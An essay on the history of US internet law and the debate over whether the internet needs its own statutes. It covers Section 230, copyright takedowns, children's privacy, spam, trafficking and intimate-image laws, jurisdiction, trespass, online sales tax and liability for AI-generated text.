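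Laws also face a political check, because voters can see who made them. Lessig gives the example of an AOL chat room that admitted only 23 people. Someone at AOL had chosen that number, but users were likely to think it was how chat rooms worked. A government could exploit this. The Reagan administration barred doctors at family planning clinics it funded from discussing abortion as a method of family planning, a rule the US Supreme Court reviewed in Rust v. Sullivan. Many patients would have assumed that the doctor, not the government, was steering them away from abortion. Lessig feared that governments could hide far more of their policies in software. They could also ask for more than they needed, such as an online identity card that reveals a user's nationality as well as her age, and then use it for many other restrictions.

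He therefore wanted governments that regulate through code to do so openly and to go no further than their stated aim requires. In his magazine column *The Code Is the Law*, Lessig (1999) added that open code, which anyone with the skill can read, makes this easier, and that companies with closed code could at least publish the rules it contains.

A dispute over junk email shows how private rules can operate without these checks. In late 1998 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that some of its mail was not arriving. The volunteers who ran a blacklist called ORBS had decided that MIT's settings did too little to stop spammers and had listed MIT without notice. Hewlett-Packard used the list, so it rejected mail from MIT. MIT planned to reject Hewlett-Packard's mail in return, until ORBS's network provider cut ORBS off for breaking the provider's terms of service.

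This was the kind of self-regulation that Johnson and Post favoured, but leaving was not a practical remedy for MIT's staff, who needed to write to people at Hewlett-Packard. Lessig did not blame the volunteers, since no law dealt with the problem. He thought a law requiring senders to label junk mail, or allowing claims for trespass, would be simpler and fairer.

Post, one of Lessig's critics, titled his review of Lessig's book on the subject *What Larry Doesn't Get*. But in *Lessig's "Code" at 10*, Post (2009) described the book's main idea, that code is law on the internet, as rich and even profound.

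### Talking past each other

| | Should law schools teach internet law? | May states regulate online conduct? | Does the internet need new statutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easterbrook | No, they should teach general subjects | Yes, under existing law, though none can control the whole network | Few; he wanted clearer general rules and some new property rights |
| Johnson and Post | Not discussed | Only to protect vital local interests | No; users and operators should make the rules |
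| Goldsmith | Not discussed | Yes, as with other cross-border conduct | No position on particular laws |
| Lessig | Yes, for what it teaches about all law | Yes, openly and narrowly | Sometimes, for example on browsers, personal data and spam |

Law schools did not follow Easterbrook's advice. *Foreword* (Bernstein 1998), a Chicago law professor's introduction to a symposium on the internet, lists courses at Yale, Arkansas and North Carolina. Bernstein asked her contributors what the internet could teach about law in general, which was also Lessig's question. H2O's *An Open Internet Law Casebook* still sets Goldsmith against Johnson and Post and has students decide who has the better argument, and H2O's *Case Studies in Public & Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* assigns part of Lessig's article. Easterbrook had predicted that such courses would be shallow, so their popularity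 does not refute him. A better reply is Lessig's general lesson that designers can make rules without the checks that bind legislators. But a course on regulation could teach that lesson too, with the internet as its main example.

Goldsmith had the better argument about state power. Even Easterbrook, who thought ordinary law could handle most of the internet, had written that China must follow the international consensus if it wanted access to other networks. Two years later, Goldsmith listed China among the countries that sent internet traffic through central filters. In *Code v2*, Lessig (2006) wrote that the confidence of the "Internet exceptionalists" had waned. Their worry about overlapping laws has a firmer basis than their prediction that governments would be powerless, because the overlap becomes a bigger problem as enforcement improves. Goldsmith accepted that the overlap was a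 real problem but denied that it was unique to the internet.

The need for new statutes got the least attention. Easterbrook disagreed with Johnson and Post about whether the internet was different, but all three wanted to let its users make their own arrangements. Easterbrook wanted courts to enforce property rights and contracts online as they did elsewhere, while Johnson and Post wanted courts to defer to rules made online. The debate therefore does not support the conclusion that a technology needs a special statute simply because it is different.

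Lessig proposed actual statutes, but he did not really answer Easterbrook's warning about legislating for a technology that changes quickly. His browser rule, for example, would now be too narrow if its purpose was to keep pornography from children, because they can also reach it through phone apps that are not browsers. A rule requiring the signal in any software that gives access to the web would have lasted longer. Easterbrook's preferred remedy also has a drawback, because while legislators wait to understand a technology, its designers settle many of the rules themselves. Congress did not wait for the dispute to be settled. In 1996 it passed Section 230, which generally protects online services from liability for what their users post.

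## Special statutes for the internet and their results, 1996 to 2026

Congress passed six internet statutes between 1996 and 2000, while law professors were still debating whether the internet needed its own law. The Clinton administration had announced that "the private sector should lead", and most of the six statutes protected internet companies or required little of them. Congress later added statutes on junk email, sex trafficking and intimate images.

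### Two libel cases and Section 230

Under libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for printing someone else's libel almost as if it had written the libel itself. A distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel and kept selling the book.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor of a newsletter that a contractor had uploaded and nobody at CompuServe had read first. In 1995 a New York state judge reached the opposite result for Prodigy, a rival service. A user of a Prodigy bulletin board had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. The judge held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it had advertised its editorial control over the site. Stratton Oakmont later dropped the suit in return for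 an apology.

Under these two rulings, a service that ignored its users' posts was legally safer than one that tried to remove the worst posts. The Prodigy judge expected customers to pay more for a supervised service, which would cover the extra risk. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, Chander (2014) doubts this because a company can easily search for indecent words but cannot easily check the factual claims in thousands of posts.

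Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act. Under that section, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, but the main protection does not depend on removing anything. Section 230 does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and whoever wrote the material remains liable for it.

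Congress did not mention distributors, so a court had to decide whether a service was still liable after someone complained. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user had advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and, at one point, an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first post, but others followed, and he sued AOL over its delay in removing the posts. A federal appeals court ruled for AOL in 1997. It reasoned that if a complaint could make a service liable, the service would remove whatever anyone complained about, true or false. Other courts read the law the same way.

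If the purpose of Section 230 was to let services moderate without fear of liability, the *Zeran* reading is too broad, because it protects even a service that knows about a libel and does nothing. The reading also gives online publishers an advantage over printed ones. Chander cites a comparison with *Soldier of Fortune* magazine, which a court held liable for millions of dollars in 1992 over an advertisement that led to a contract killing. An online newspaper could have avoided that liability.

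### The rules on indecency

The rest of the Communications Decency Act was meant to restrict what people posted online. It criminalized showing indecent material to anyone under 18, unless the site had taken precautions such as asking for a credit card. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck this ban down. It found the wording so vague that it might cover a serious discussion of birth control or prison rape. Most sites had no affordable way to check ages, so the Act would also have kept adults from material they had a right to see. The Court left in place the Act's ban on obscenity, which courts had already defined in cases about books and films.

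The companies therefore kept their protection under Section 230 without the duties that Congress had passed with it. The courts also blocked a narrower 1998 law, the Child Online Protection Act, which never took effect.

The ban of 1996 was too early and too broad, and part of the reasoning in *Reno* depended on the technology of 1997. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a narrower Texas law, passed a quarter of a century after the ban, that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The law covers only sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Age checks had also become easier to buy, which fits Goldsmith's forecast that filtering would become cheaper.

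### A copyright shield with conditions

Courts had also disagreed about whether hosts were liable when their users infringed copyright. In 1993 a Florida judge held a bulletin board operator liable for *Playboy* photographs that its users had uploaded, but in 1995 Judge Whyte refused to hold Netcom directly liable for copying a user's posts. Section 230 did not settle the question because it excludes intellectual property law. Congress addressed it in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which also contains the rules on digital locks that Lessig criticised.

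Under the safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host is not liable for damages over its users' uploads if it does not know about the copying, removes material promptly after a proper notice from the copyright owner, and closes the accounts of repeat offenders. The user can send a counter-notice, and the host may then restore the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. Anyone who knowingly lies in a notice can be liable for the resulting harm.

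Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007 over clips from its television programmes. In 2013 a judge ruled that the safe harbour protected YouTube because the company had removed the clips it was told about. The two sides later settled.

Hosts also received many mistaken or questionable notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's search engine over six months. In 4.2 per cent, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would mean about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set. Another 28.4 per cent were questionable for other reasons, such as possible fair use. Software had generated most of the requests.

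These figures count faulty requests, some of which hosts rejected. They still support the worry behind *Zeran*, because a host risks losing its protection if it refuses a notice and risks very little if it obeys a bad one. The problem would probably be worse for libel. A host can compare an uploaded film with the original, but it usually cannot tell whether a restaurant served spoiled fish. Copyright complaints are therefore easier to handle through a notice system, and their record does not show that the same system would work for every kind of complaint.

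The US Copyright Office concluded in 2020 that the balance had tilted against copyright owners, while Urban and her colleagues were more concerned about users. Congress has not changed the law's basic terms to favor either group.

### Whether the law made Silicon Valley

Chander argues that these shields, together with weak privacy rules, explain much of the American lead in internet services. He imagines an investor in 2005 considering a start-up that lets millions of people share photos and videos. If the company had to check every upload, as a publisher does, or pay damages for what it missed, lawsuits could wipe out the investment. Firms in Europe and Asia faced more of this risk. Google and Yahoo, for example, placed their search servers outside Japan because they feared that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal.

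He considers this a deliberate, if patchy, industrial policy, and compares it to how American judges adapted liability rules to help nineteenth-century industry. He also accepts that it harmed some people, including those whom users defamed and those whose data the companies collected.

The argument is persuasive about the risk to investors but weaker about how much of the industry's success the law explains. America also had more venture capital and a huge market in one language. Chander acknowledges that law works differently in different settings, and a comparison of a few countries cannot separate these causes. Google also helped fund the research.

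Even if the shields mattered, Chander's evidence does not show that the broad one was necessary. YouTube grew under the copyright safe harbour, which requires a host to act on complaints. American hosts had no such duty for libel and most other wrongs, while a 2000 EU directive protected hosts only if they acted once they knew about illegal material. A conditional shield might have slowed growth somewhat and prevented some harm, but nobody can say how much of either, because Congress never tried one for libel.

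### The age of thirteen

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, surveyed 212 children's websites and found that 89 per cent collected personal information. Fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it. The United States had no broad privacy statute to deal with this, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) the same year. COPPA requires sites aimed at children under 13, and sites that know a user is under 13, to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before they collect the child's data.

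Congress fixed the age limit in the statute but let the FTC write the detailed rules, so the FTC has been able to update the rules while the age limit has stayed the same. In 2013 it expanded the definition of personal information to include photographs, location data and the identifiers that advertisers use to track people. In 2025 it added fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data. Congress could hardly have listed all of these in 1998. The FTC has also obtained large settlements, including $170 million from Google in 2019 over YouTube and $275 million from the games company Epic in 2022.

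The FTC cannot change COPPA's age threshold of 13. General social networks responded to it by banning younger children, and enforced the ban mostly by asking for a date of birth. danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 American parents in 2011. Of those with a 12-year-old, 55 per cent said the child had a Facebook account, although Facebook's minimum age was 13. Most of these parents had known when the child signed up, and about three quarters had helped. In those families, the law had given parents a reason to teach their children to lie about their age, and the site treated the children as older than they were.

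COPPA's age cutoff is also too low if the purpose is to protect minors, since the law gives a 13-year-old no protection. The knowledge rule is part of the problem, because a service with a general audience has duties only if it actually knows that a user is a child. This gives the service a reason not to find out.

### A ceiling on spam rules

By 2003 about half of all email was spam, and more than thirty states had laws against it. California had passed the strictest, which would have required marketers to get a recipient's consent in advance and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. Large mailers lobbied for a single national rule, and Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on 1 January 2004, the day California's law was due to begin.

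CAN-SPAM lets anyone send commercial email without permission until the recipient objects. Senders must use honest headers and subject lines, give a postal address, and stop within ten working days of being asked. Recipients cannot sue, though the FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can. The Act displaces state laws on commercial email except those against falsehood and deception. States therefore cannot go beyond these weak federal rules for honest but unwanted mail.

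Spam grew after the Act passed. The security firm MessageLabs estimated that it made up 89 per cent of email in 2010. Kaspersky put the share at less than half in 2023, and people see even less spam than that because mail providers filter it. Other measures seem to have done more than the statute. In November 2008, two network companies cut off McColo, a Californian hosting firm that spammers used, and spam worldwide dropped by more than half within days, although it recovered over the following months. In 2005 the FTC advised Congress that spammers would ignore a compulsory label, which Lessig had suggested, and Congress did not adopt the idea.

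California's law would probably not have stopped most spam either. The worst senders hid their identities or worked abroad, and European countries with consent rules also received plenty of spam. Pre-emption mainly kept Californians from suing domestic companies that could be found and made to pay. It also meant that nobody learned whether consent rules would have changed how those companies behaved. Legitimate marketers did adopt the unsubscribe link, and that modest requirement still works.

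### The trafficking exception

Section 230 helped protect Backpage, a classified advertising site where traffickers sold sex with children. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by three women who, as teenagers, had been advertised on the site by traffickers. Congress responded in 2018 with FOSTA, the first major exception to Section 230. The law made it a federal crime to run a site with intent to promote prostitution, let states prosecute sites for similar conduct, and let victims sue sites that knowingly took part in trafficking.

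*Sex Trafficking*, a 2021 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, found that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once, in June 2020. Prosecutors said they had seldom used it because it was new and other criminal laws already worked well. From 2014 to 2020, the Justice Department brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such platforms, three of them over Backpage. In March 2021, a court dismissed the only claim for damages that had been brought under the new provision.

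Section 230 had never limited federal prosecutions, so the gap in federal criminal law was small. Federal agents seized Backpage in April 2018, days before FOSTA became law. Victims who wanted to sue did face a gap, but they needed a site that a court could reach, and many operators had moved abroad. The auditors found that these moves had made evidence harder to gather, though they could not separate the effect of FOSTA from that of the seizure.

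FOSTA also affected lawful activity. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements after the Senate vote in March 2018 because it could not be sure which would make it liable. Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* cites studies suggesting that the law probably increased the danger to sex workers, who lost sites where they had advertised and shared information, and had to work on the street. The law was meant to stop people being forced into sex, but it was too broad for that purpose because the crime covered "prostitution" as well as trafficking.

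### Forty-eight hours

Before 2025, someone who found an intimate picture of herself online could send the host a copyright notice if she had taken the picture, because she owned the copyright. She usually could not if a former partner had taken it or software had made it. Section 230 prevented most other claims against the host.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, without consent. Platforms must provide a way to report the images and must remove them and any copies within 48 hours, according to an FTC notice reprinted by Hays Post (2026). This duty covers fakes made with any tool, which should help the rule to last. Platforms had a year to prepare. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites on 20 May 2026, the day after the deadline, according to Newsroom America.

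The Act resembles the copyright system but omits the counter-notice and any penalty for false complaints. Critics fear that people will use it to remove lawful pictures, and platforms have a strong incentive to comply because the Act protects them when they remove content in good faith. But hosts can judge an intimate image more easily than a libel, and removing a lawful picture does less harm than letting an unlawful one spread for weeks. It is too early for figures on faulty reports.

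American law now has different answers for a host that receives a complaint about something a user posted.

| What the user posted | Main statute | The host's position after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A libel | Section 230 (1996) | No duty to act |
| A copied film | Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) | Must remove it promptly to keep the safe harbour |
| An advertisement for a trafficked person | FOSTA (2018) | May be liable if it knowingly takes part |
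| An intimate image without consent | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Must remove it and its copies within 48 hours |

### Courts narrow the shield

While Congress added exceptions, courts decided how far Section 230 extended to services that did more than store posts. Many adopted a material contribution test, under which a service loses protection if it helped make the content unlawful. The leading example is a 2008 ruling on the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. Section 230 protected the site for discriminatory preferences that users wrote in an open text box, but not for the search system it built to sort listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether people had children.

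Recommendation software was harder to classify. Several appeals courts held that an algorithm was neutral if it treated harmful posts like any others. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of an American student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015 had sued, arguing that YouTube recommended the group's videos. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan said the justices were not the nine greatest experts on the internet, a concern similar to Easterbrook's. In May 2023 the Court ruled in a companion case against Twitter that similar facts did not amount to aiding terrorism, and it sent the Google case back without interpreting Section 230.

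Lower courts have since allowed more claims about how companies design their products. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" the app had shown her. On 10 April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's attorney general proceed against Meta over Instagram features that allegedly exploit young users' vulnerability to addiction, according to Mondaq's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. The state relied on its ordinary law against unfair and deceptive business practices.

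In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in thousands of similar suits that Section 230 is a defence against liability but does not give companies immunity from being sued (Axios, *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*, 2026). In March a jury had already found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman.

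The distinction affects when a company can appeal a trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case. A company with immunity from suit can appeal at once, but one with only a defence usually has to wait until the case is over. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that early dismissal is the main value of the law, because sites will delete lawful posts to avoid the cost of a trial. The Ninth Circuit had itself warned against "death by ten thousand duck-bites" in its 2008 Roommates ruling. The digital rights group EFF objects that a three-judge panel could not set aside that ruling, which a larger panel of the court had made.

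Trial judges may still dismiss a case at the start under Section 230, but companies can no longer appeal immediately when a judge refuses to do so. Critics are right that delay is expensive, especially for small sites such as volunteer forums, which can afford a trial much less easily than Meta can.

### Text written by AI

Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else provided. A chatbot's answer draws on other people's writing and on the user's question, but the company's software generates the words. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out the arguments for and against applying the protection to such answers.

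The argument for protecting language models relies on court rulings about search engines. In one lawsuit, Google's results page had run together snippets of text so that they seemed to link a man to a case about indecency with a child. An appeals court held that Google was protected because it had only cut and reformatted other people's text. Two trial courts also protected search engines that suggested defamatory search terms, since the suggestions reflected what other people had typed and written. The argument is that a language model likewise predicts the next word from existing text and produces nothing until somebody asks.

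A lawsuit against Microsoft shows the weakness of comparing generative AI to a search engine. The plaintiff complained that an AI summary on Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about a man of similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact may have come from someone else's page, but the software combined them as if they described one person. Under the material contribution test, that is a good reason to deny Section 230 protection, and the reason is stronger when a chatbot invents an accusation. A chatbot that quotes a web page accurately is closer to a search engine. Protection may therefore vary from one sentence of a chatbot's output to the next.

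The Institute for Family Studies' *Learning from Section 230* argues against immunity for AI companies but adds that a platform may still be protected when users post AI-written text on it. The company that trained and tuned the model is in a different position from the platform that hosts the text.

A court in Munich applied similar reasoning under German law in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had tied two publishers to scams, though none of the linked sources made those connections. Techdirt reported that the court treated the summary as Google's own content and barred the company from repeating the claims.

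If American courts agree, AI companies may ask Congress for immunity of their own. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) includes a call for a new, tailored immunity. Miers, one of its interviewees, finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when it has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them. Immunity on those terms would be closer to the copyright safe harbour than to Section 230, because a company would have to take precautions to qualify.

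### Thirty years of proposed repairs

The Congressional Research Service describes the text of Section 230 as mostly unchanged since 1996, although members of Congress have introduced many bills to amend it. In December 2025 five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would repeal Section 230 two years after passage. In the House, Harriet Hageman, a Republican from Wyoming, proposed that Section 230 expire on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Congress.wiki's page on her bill, the *Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act*, records no progress after its introduction.

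The sponsors agree on repeal for opposite reasons. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, wants people harmed online to be able to sue, which would push companies to remove more content. Congresswoman Harriet Hageman complains that companies remove too much. In *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), her office also argues that Congress should attach an expiry date whenever it grants such broad protection, because technology will change faster than the law. An expiry date in 1996 would at least have forced both groups to negotiate. Repeal without a replacement would bring back the choice that services faced after the Prodigy ruling. Experts quoted by The Washington Times (2026) expect platforms either to censor too much or to stop moderating.

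The children's rules are similarly stuck. The House passed a package on online safety and privacy for children and teenagers in June 2026. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless" and that a Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own. The age threshold set in 1998 remains in force while the two chambers disagree.

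Congress has found it easier to add narrow rules for victims whom nobody wants to oppose, as it did with FOSTA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes the latest attempt. Durbin and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, want victims of child sexual abuse to be able to sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated it. By mid-November their bill was part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. The Senate had passed a separate bill in January to let people sue over sexual deepfakes, but the House had not taken it up.

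A narrow bill that passes can still fail in practice if companies' contracts send the new claims to private arbitration. At a November hearing on the gaming platform Roblox, the law professor Myriam Gilles told senators that a right to sue means little if the claim ends in arbitration. The day before, Hawley and Durbin had introduced another bill to keep companies from relying on arbitration agreements when a child is harmed online.

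## Internet questions left to existing law, 1996 to 2018

Section 230 kept most disputes over users' posts out of court, but Congress left many other internet questions to existing law or made only small changes to it. Easterbrook had predicted that existing law would work, because most behaviour in cyberspace was "easy to classify under current property principles". Courts had to apply pre-web rules on contracts, jurisdiction, trespass and sales tax, and a federal agency did the same for privacy.

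### Terms inside the box

Easterbrook soon heard a case himself, involving ProCD, a company that had spent more than $10 million compiling listings from over 3,000 telephone directories. ProCD sold the listings on disc to the public for about $150 and charged businesses more. Copyright probably did not protect the listings, because the Supreme Court had held in 1991 that an ordinary alphabetical phone book was not original enough. ProCD therefore relied on a licence that limited the cheaper version to non-commercial use.

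In 1994, Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap version of ProCD's listings at a shop in Madison, Wisconsin, and sold web access to them for less than ProCD charged businesses. The licence was inside the box. According to *ProCD v. Zeidenberg in Context*, the only notice of it on the outside was a line of six- or seven-point type at the bottom. The trial judge ruled that Zeidenberg had not agreed to terms he could not see when he paid.

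In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, Easterbrook (1996) reversed that ruling under the Uniform Commercial Code, which lets a seller decide how a buyer accepts an offer. ProCD's software displayed the licence and would not run until the user accepted it, and a buyer who disliked the terms could return the box for a refund. Easterbrook pointed out that people also pay for insurance policies, airline tickets and radios before they read the terms.

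Special laws on software licences were less successful. Louisiana passed one, but a federal appeals court held in 1988 that federal law displaced it. The Code's drafters worked on a new article for software, which became a separate model act that only Virginia and Maryland adopted. Courts also limited Easterbrook's rule. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that Netscape had put below its download button, where users could easily miss them.

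Ordinary contract law therefore dealt fairly quickly with whether a contract exists, but it has done less about unfair terms. Easterbrook left courts free to reject grossly unfair ("unconscionable") terms but otherwise relied on competition between sellers, as he had in his Chicago talk.

### Signatures without ink

Some contracts, including most sales of goods for $500 or more, are enforceable only with a signed writing. In 1869 a New Hampshire court stretched this rule, reasoning that a contract made by telegraph could count as written. Courts would probably have said the same about email, but a bank that wanted to move thousands of loans online needed more certainty.

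In 1995, Utah passed a special law that gave legal force to signatures made with one technology, public-key cryptography, and allowed the state to license companies to vouch for the signers. Few people used the system, and Utah repealed the law in 2006.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model state law of 1999, and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 both provide that a signature or contract is not invalid merely because it is electronic. Neither requires a particular technology, so a typed name or a click can count if the person meant to sign. Ordinary contract law still governs other issues, such as fraud and mistake. E-SIGN does not cover a few kinds of documents, such as wills and eviction notices. Every state except New York, which has its own statute, eventually adopted the model act.

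These are special laws, but they only let general law apply to a new medium. One short provision also removed the doubt about hundreds of older statutes that required a writing or a signature, which a court could not easily have done.

### A special test for websites

Under the "minimum contacts" rule, which the Supreme Court set out in 1945, an American court can hear a case against an out-of-state defendant only if the defendant has enough contact with the state. A website is visible in every state, and by 1996 judges disagreed about whether that counted as enough contact. A federal judge in Connecticut allowed a suit against a Massachusetts company because about 10,000 Connecticut residents could visit its site and it had a toll-free number. A judge in New York refused to hear a suit against a Missouri jazz club whose site listed its concerts.

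In *Zippo Manufacturing Company v. Zippo Dot Com* (1997), Sean McLaughlin, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, proposed a sliding scale for deciding where a website's owner can be sued. Under it, a company that does business over the internet can be sued where its customers live, but one that only posts information cannot. For sites in between, the answer depends on how interactive and commercial they are.

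Judge McLaughlin could have decided the Zippo case without his sliding scale for websites. The maker of Zippo lighters, based in Pennsylvania, sued a Californian news service over the service's name, and the service had sold subscriptions to about 3,000 Pennsylvanians. A magazine publisher with that many subscribers in the state would also have had to answer a suit there. McLaughlin wrote that results should not differ just because business takes place online, and he thought his scale followed established principles. But other courts adopted it as the test for internet cases.

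The scale soon became less useful because almost every site had a login or a shop, so interactivity was little evidence of whether a company had aimed its business at a particular state. The federal appeals court in Chicago, on which Easterbrook sat, heard a case against a New Mexico company that sold cigarettes online to people in Illinois. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Foreign internet seller can be sued* (2010) reports that the court used the traditional inquiry and let Illinois sue, since the company wanted a national business "with none of the exposure".

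A year later the same court reached the opposite result for a dating site. The site was interactive, but the plaintiff's only evidence was that 20 people with Illinois addresses had at some point created free profiles, and the court found the connection with Illinois too weak. Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2011) describes these cases as a shift from whether a site is interactive to whether it targets the state.

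Courts were still moving away from the *Zippo* test in 2017, when a federal court in Kansas rejected it. In the meantime, people paid lawyers to argue about where a case belonged before any judge considered who was right. Ordinary law gave better answers than the special test, but judges had invented that test themselves, so leaving a question to the courts does not guarantee that they will avoid making special rules for a new technology.

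### Robots and unwanted email

Trespass to chattels is an old tort that covers interference with someone's movable property, short of taking it. In 1996 a California court applied it to people who had tied up a phone company's lines by using automated dialling to search for its access codes. Federal courts then used it against spammers who clogged email systems.

In 2000, eBay used the tort of trespass to chattels against Bidder's Edge, a site that let shoppers compare listings from many auction sites. Its software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day, between 1 and 2 per cent of eBay's traffic. eBay compared this to sending an army of robots into a competitor's shop to check prices, but the judge rejected the comparison. He did not think the visits alone justified an order, but he ordered Bidder's Edge to stop because other companies might copy it and together overload eBay's computers.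 This stretched the tort to cover harm that had not happened. Bidder's Edge closed in 2001.

Intel went further in a suit against Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former engineer. Over 21 months he had sent six mass emails to thousands of Intel employees, criticising how the company treated them. He took people off his list when they asked. Intel had no evidence that the messages slowed its computers, but complained that they distracted its staff. A trial judge barred him from emailing Intel's addresses, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the ban in *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* (2001).

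The California Supreme Court's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) reversed this by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the tort protects property, and Intel's computers had worked as intended. It compared the emails to an unpleasant letter, which may upset the reader but does not damage the mailbox. Justice Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting, imagined a candidate who paints slogans in washable paint on a rival's campaign cars. The cars still run, but the rival's workers have to clean them. The majority answered that an email system is communications equipment, and Hamidi had used Intel's to communicate.

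The court said it was not giving email any special immunity. Intel could have sued Hamidi if he had libelled the company or wrongfully interfered with its contracts. The court also read the eBay ruling narrowly, as a case about a real threat to eBay's computers.

Law professor Richard Epstein asked the court to treat a server like land, so that any unwanted entry would be a trespass. He expected owners to let people in, or sell them access, whenever that made sense. This was close to Easterbrook's advice to create property rights and let people bargain, though his other advice, to apply existing law, favoured Hamidi. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of law professors, replied that under Epstein's rule everyone would need permission from the owner of every server their messages passed through. The majority decided it would be rash to choose between these views and left any new right to the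 legislature.

### Twenty-six years of untaxed sofas

In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court followed an earlier mail-order case and ruled that a state could make a business collect sales tax only if the business had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. In a state with a 6 per cent tax, a local shop had to charge $1,060 for a $1,000 sofa, while an online seller with no presence in the state could charge $1,000. The buyer legally owed the $60 in tax, but almost nobody paid it. In the 27 states that let people report this tax on their income tax returns, only 1 or 2 per cent of returns included any.

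In 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which placed a moratorium on new taxes on internet access and on taxes that singled out online commerce. Congress made the moratorium permanent in 2016. The Act did not exempt online shopping from ordinary sales tax. Online sellers' sales tax advantage came from *Quill*, which applied equally to paper catalogues.

At first the lost revenue was small. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated in *Sales Taxes* (2000) that internet sales would cost states and local governments less than 2 per cent of their sales tax revenue that year, or at most about $4 billion. Its scenarios for 2003 ranged from less than 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. GAO's *Sales Taxes* (2017) estimated that taxing all remote sales, including catalogue sales, could raise another $8 billion to $13 billion in 2017, or 2 to 4 per cent of revenue. By then, states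 could already require sellers to collect 75 to 80 per cent of the tax due on remote sales.

*Wayfair Revenue Estimates Come Up Short* (2019), from the National Taxpayers Union, a lobby group that favours lower taxes, found that states expected just over a quarter of the revenue that advocates of a change had promised. But the loss still mattered to shops that competed with untaxed sellers.

In June 2018, the Supreme Court overruled *Quill* by five votes to four in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*. South Dakota's law applied to sellers with more than $100,000 in annual sales to the state or at least 200 transactions there. By June 2021, all 45 states with a statewide sales tax had adopted rules for remote sellers, GAO told a Senate committee in 2022. State and local governments collected about $30 billion from remote sales in 2021, according to GAO's *Remote Sales Tax* (2022). Some of this was not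 new money, because many large sellers had already been collecting the tax and online shopping had grown during the pandemic.

The ruling also shifted costs to online sellers. In 2022, the sales threshold was $100,000 in most states but $500,000 in California and Texas, and some states counted transactions as well. Sellers had to buy software and keep up with changes in many places, and some limited their sales to certain states to stay below the threshold. The Supreme Court could remove the physical-presence rule but not create a single national tax return. GAO recommended that Congress consider setting national limits.

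The delay lasted so long partly because the Court and Congress could each leave the problem to the other. In 1992 the Court invited Congress to change the rule. Members introduced many bills over the following decades, but none became law. Lower courts had to follow *Quill* even as its effects grew. The problem was the general rule, which was based on the assumption that a company with many customers in a state would usually have a building or staff there.

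### Privacy by promise

The Federal Trade Commission Act has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938. In 1998 the FTC used it for its first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, which hosted people's home pages. The agency alleged that GeoCities had misled members about how it would use the personal details they gave at sign-up. The company settled and agreed to post a clear privacy notice.

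This approach needed no new statute and worked for any technology, but it did not reach companies that made no promises. In 2000 a majority of the FTC's commissioners asked Congress for a general online privacy law, but Congress did not pass one. A California law that took effect in 2004 required commercial sites that collected Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it, so sites across the country had to make promises that the FTC could enforce.

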